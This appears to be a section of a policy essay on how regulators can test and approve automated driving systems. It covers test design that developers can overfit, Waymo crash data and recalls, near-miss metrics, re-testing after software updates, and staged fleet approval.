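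Publishing test parameters helps different authorities reach the same verdict, but it also lets developers train for those parameters. This matters more when the driving is more varied. In March 2026 the European Commission amended the regulation so that manufacturers could get approval for automated parking systems in unlimited numbers, with validation through selected scenarios. Relying on selected scenarios is easier to defend for a car moving very slowly through a car park than for one crossing a city. The EU is expected to take the UN regulation into its own approval system soon after the regulation is adopted, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

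China is introducing mandatory standards for assisted driving in January 2027 and for automated driving in July 2027. Its representative told UNECE's working party that the national rules on automated driving build on the draft of GTR 26 and add more detailed provisions (UNECE). The added detail should make approval decisions in China more consistent, but any detail that specifies test cases will also make them easier to train for. The standard for assisted driving also has to address the risk of driver inattention, because safety depends on the driver as well as the car.

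### The dispute over a national driving test

The United States has no federal test that an ADS must pass. Henry Liu wants one as a minimum requirement, to keep poor systems off the road. Opponents can reply that passing would prove little and that the public would read too much into it. Both arguments have merit, and a calculation shows where they differ.

Suppose half the applicants have a poor system, which fails 10% of test cases, and half have a good one, which fails 0.1%. The test has 50 cases, and a system must pass all of them. The developers of poor systems fix their failures on every case that the authority has published and change nothing else.

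| Cases in the test | Chance that a poor system passes | Share of passing systems that are poor |
|---|---|---|
| 50 unseen | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 25 published and 25 unseen | 7% | 7% |
| 50 published | 100% | 51% |

When the test uses unseen cases, it removes nearly all the poor systems, as Liu wants. Using published cases is slightly worse than not testing, because the test removes none of the poor systems and a few good ones fail by bad luck.

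The opponents are right about the systems that remain. A system that fails 1 case in 1,000 passes this test 95% of the time, and one that fails 1 in 100,000 passes 99.95% of the time. Both developers could therefore advertise that their cars had passed the national driving test. A company might also cite the pass in court after a crash. Schnelle and colleagues warned that track tests could create similar false confidence.

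The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, also warned that third parties may lack the technical capacity to assess an ADS across the full range of complex situations. That is a good argument against relying on a third-party test alone, but a weaker one against using it as a minimum requirement, because Liu's team ran two of its scenarios on a Tesla without any data from the company.

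American law makes it harder to keep test cases hidden from developers. Federal vehicle standards must be objective, so that a manufacturer can work out for itself whether its vehicle complies. The Alliance therefore wants objective metrics based on scenarios. A fixed list of cases is the simplest way to provide them, but it is also the easiest to train for. Drawing cases at random from a stated range of speeds and distances could also satisfy the law, because manufacturers would know from the range exactly what their vehicles had to do.

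On balance, Liu's proposal is worth adopting if developers have not seen most of the cases beforehand and a pass only allows the applicant to move on to the rest of the assessment. Regulators should also publish which failure rates the result rules out. After 50 runs without a failure, for example, they could write "this result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 6% in these situations".

### What service data adds

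Once cars are in service, their crashes provide evidence that developers cannot rehearse for as they would for a test. Waymo, which has the largest record, analysed more than 270 million of its driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). An independent comparison by IIHS also strongly favoured Waymo's cars.

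This is much better evidence of safety than any test score. It is still weak evidence about deaths, because human drivers at the 2013 national rate would have had only about three fatal injuries in 270 million miles. It is also an average over many software versions and kinds of driving.

An average can hide a serious weakness in an uncommon situation. Suppose a fleet has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on 99.9% of its miles, but ten times the human average on the remaining 0.1%, near roadworks. The overall reduction would still be 81%, so that figure alone would not reveal the problem near roadworks.

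On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued its service on city streets. The company says nobody crashed or was hurt, so these events would not have appeared in its crash statistics. They were still good grounds for restricting the service, because a car that drives into a closed road could hit a worker the next time.

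The 82% figure can still be correct despite the freeway pause, but it isn't enough to make freeway driving acceptable. An approval decision has to consider each part of the ODD separately, and can withdraw permission for one part while leaving the rest in place.

The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their systems in service and report significant safety events (Inside Global Tech), so regulators have to decide which events count. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that the draft GTR's threshold of "medical attention" could include somebody who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. A higher threshold would reduce paperwork, but crashes with serious injuries are too rare to give early warning.

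Near misses are more frequent than crashes. The European Commission tested some warning measures on an American dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes (GlobalAutoRegs). Following distance scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. These results are promising, but they come from human drivers, and the measures may become less informative once developers know that regulators watch them. For example, a developer could increase following distances without improving how its cars respond to a closed road.

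### Fixes that have to be tested again

In the United States, a recall of an ADS is often a software update. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. In November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had written to the company about five incidents that happened after Waymo said it had updated the software to fix the problem. School buses are large and bright, and the rule to stop for them is clear, so these repeated incidents are a reason not to accept a developer's word that a fault is fixed. By the end of November 2026 Waymo had issued two more recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

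An assessor can work out how much evidence a fix requires. Suppose cars fail to stop in 1 of every 100 encounters with a school bus. The assessor needs about 300 encounters without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that an update has lowered the rate at all, and about 3,000 to show a tenfold reduction. A few demonstrations with a parked bus would prove almost nothing. Simulation can supply most of these encounters, provided the simulator reproduced the original failures before the update.

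The update might also have changed other parts of the driving. This is a particular concern with end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does the whole driving task. Japan has asked UNECE's drafting group to consider whether such systems need their own requirements, because it is hard to see how they reach decisions, reproduce their behaviour or find the root cause of an accident (GlobalAutoRegs). If nobody can tell what the update has affected, the assessor has to rerun a broad sample of tests, including unseen ones.

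A Dutch presentation to UNECE proposes that manufacturers run an audited management system for AI, covering data, training, validation and changes, so that authorities would not have to approve each model update again (GlobalAutoRegs). This would get urgent fixes onto the road sooner, but the system could gradually become very different from the one that passed the tests. As a compromise, authorities could allow urgent fixes immediately and require the updated system to pass a small, random set of unseen tests within a few weeks.

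### Approving a system in stages

Tests can't show that a system is as safe as a human driver, and service data arrives only after approval, so an authority can approve a small fleet first. The fleet's early miles then serve as a further test in which the scenarios come from real traffic.

In the RAND calculation, human drivers have about one reported injury per 1.3 million miles. Suppose an authority allows 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day. They will cover 400,000 miles in 40 days. A system ten times as dangerous as a human driver would cause about three reported injuries in that distance, and would have less than a 5% chance of causing none. If no injuries are reported, the authority can rule out a system that bad and allow a larger fleet. To show that the system is no worse than a human driver, the same 100 cars would need to drive 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, which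 would take just over a year.

The tests before approval have to rule out enough risk to make those first 40 days acceptable. If they rule out only a system a hundred times worse than a human driver, the first stage could cause about 30 injuries unless the authority stops it early. With better tests, the authority can start with more cars. It should set the stopping rules before the first car drives, including rules for events without injuries, such as entering a closed road. The developer should also freeze the software during each stage, apart from urgent fixes, so that the miles count towards a single version.
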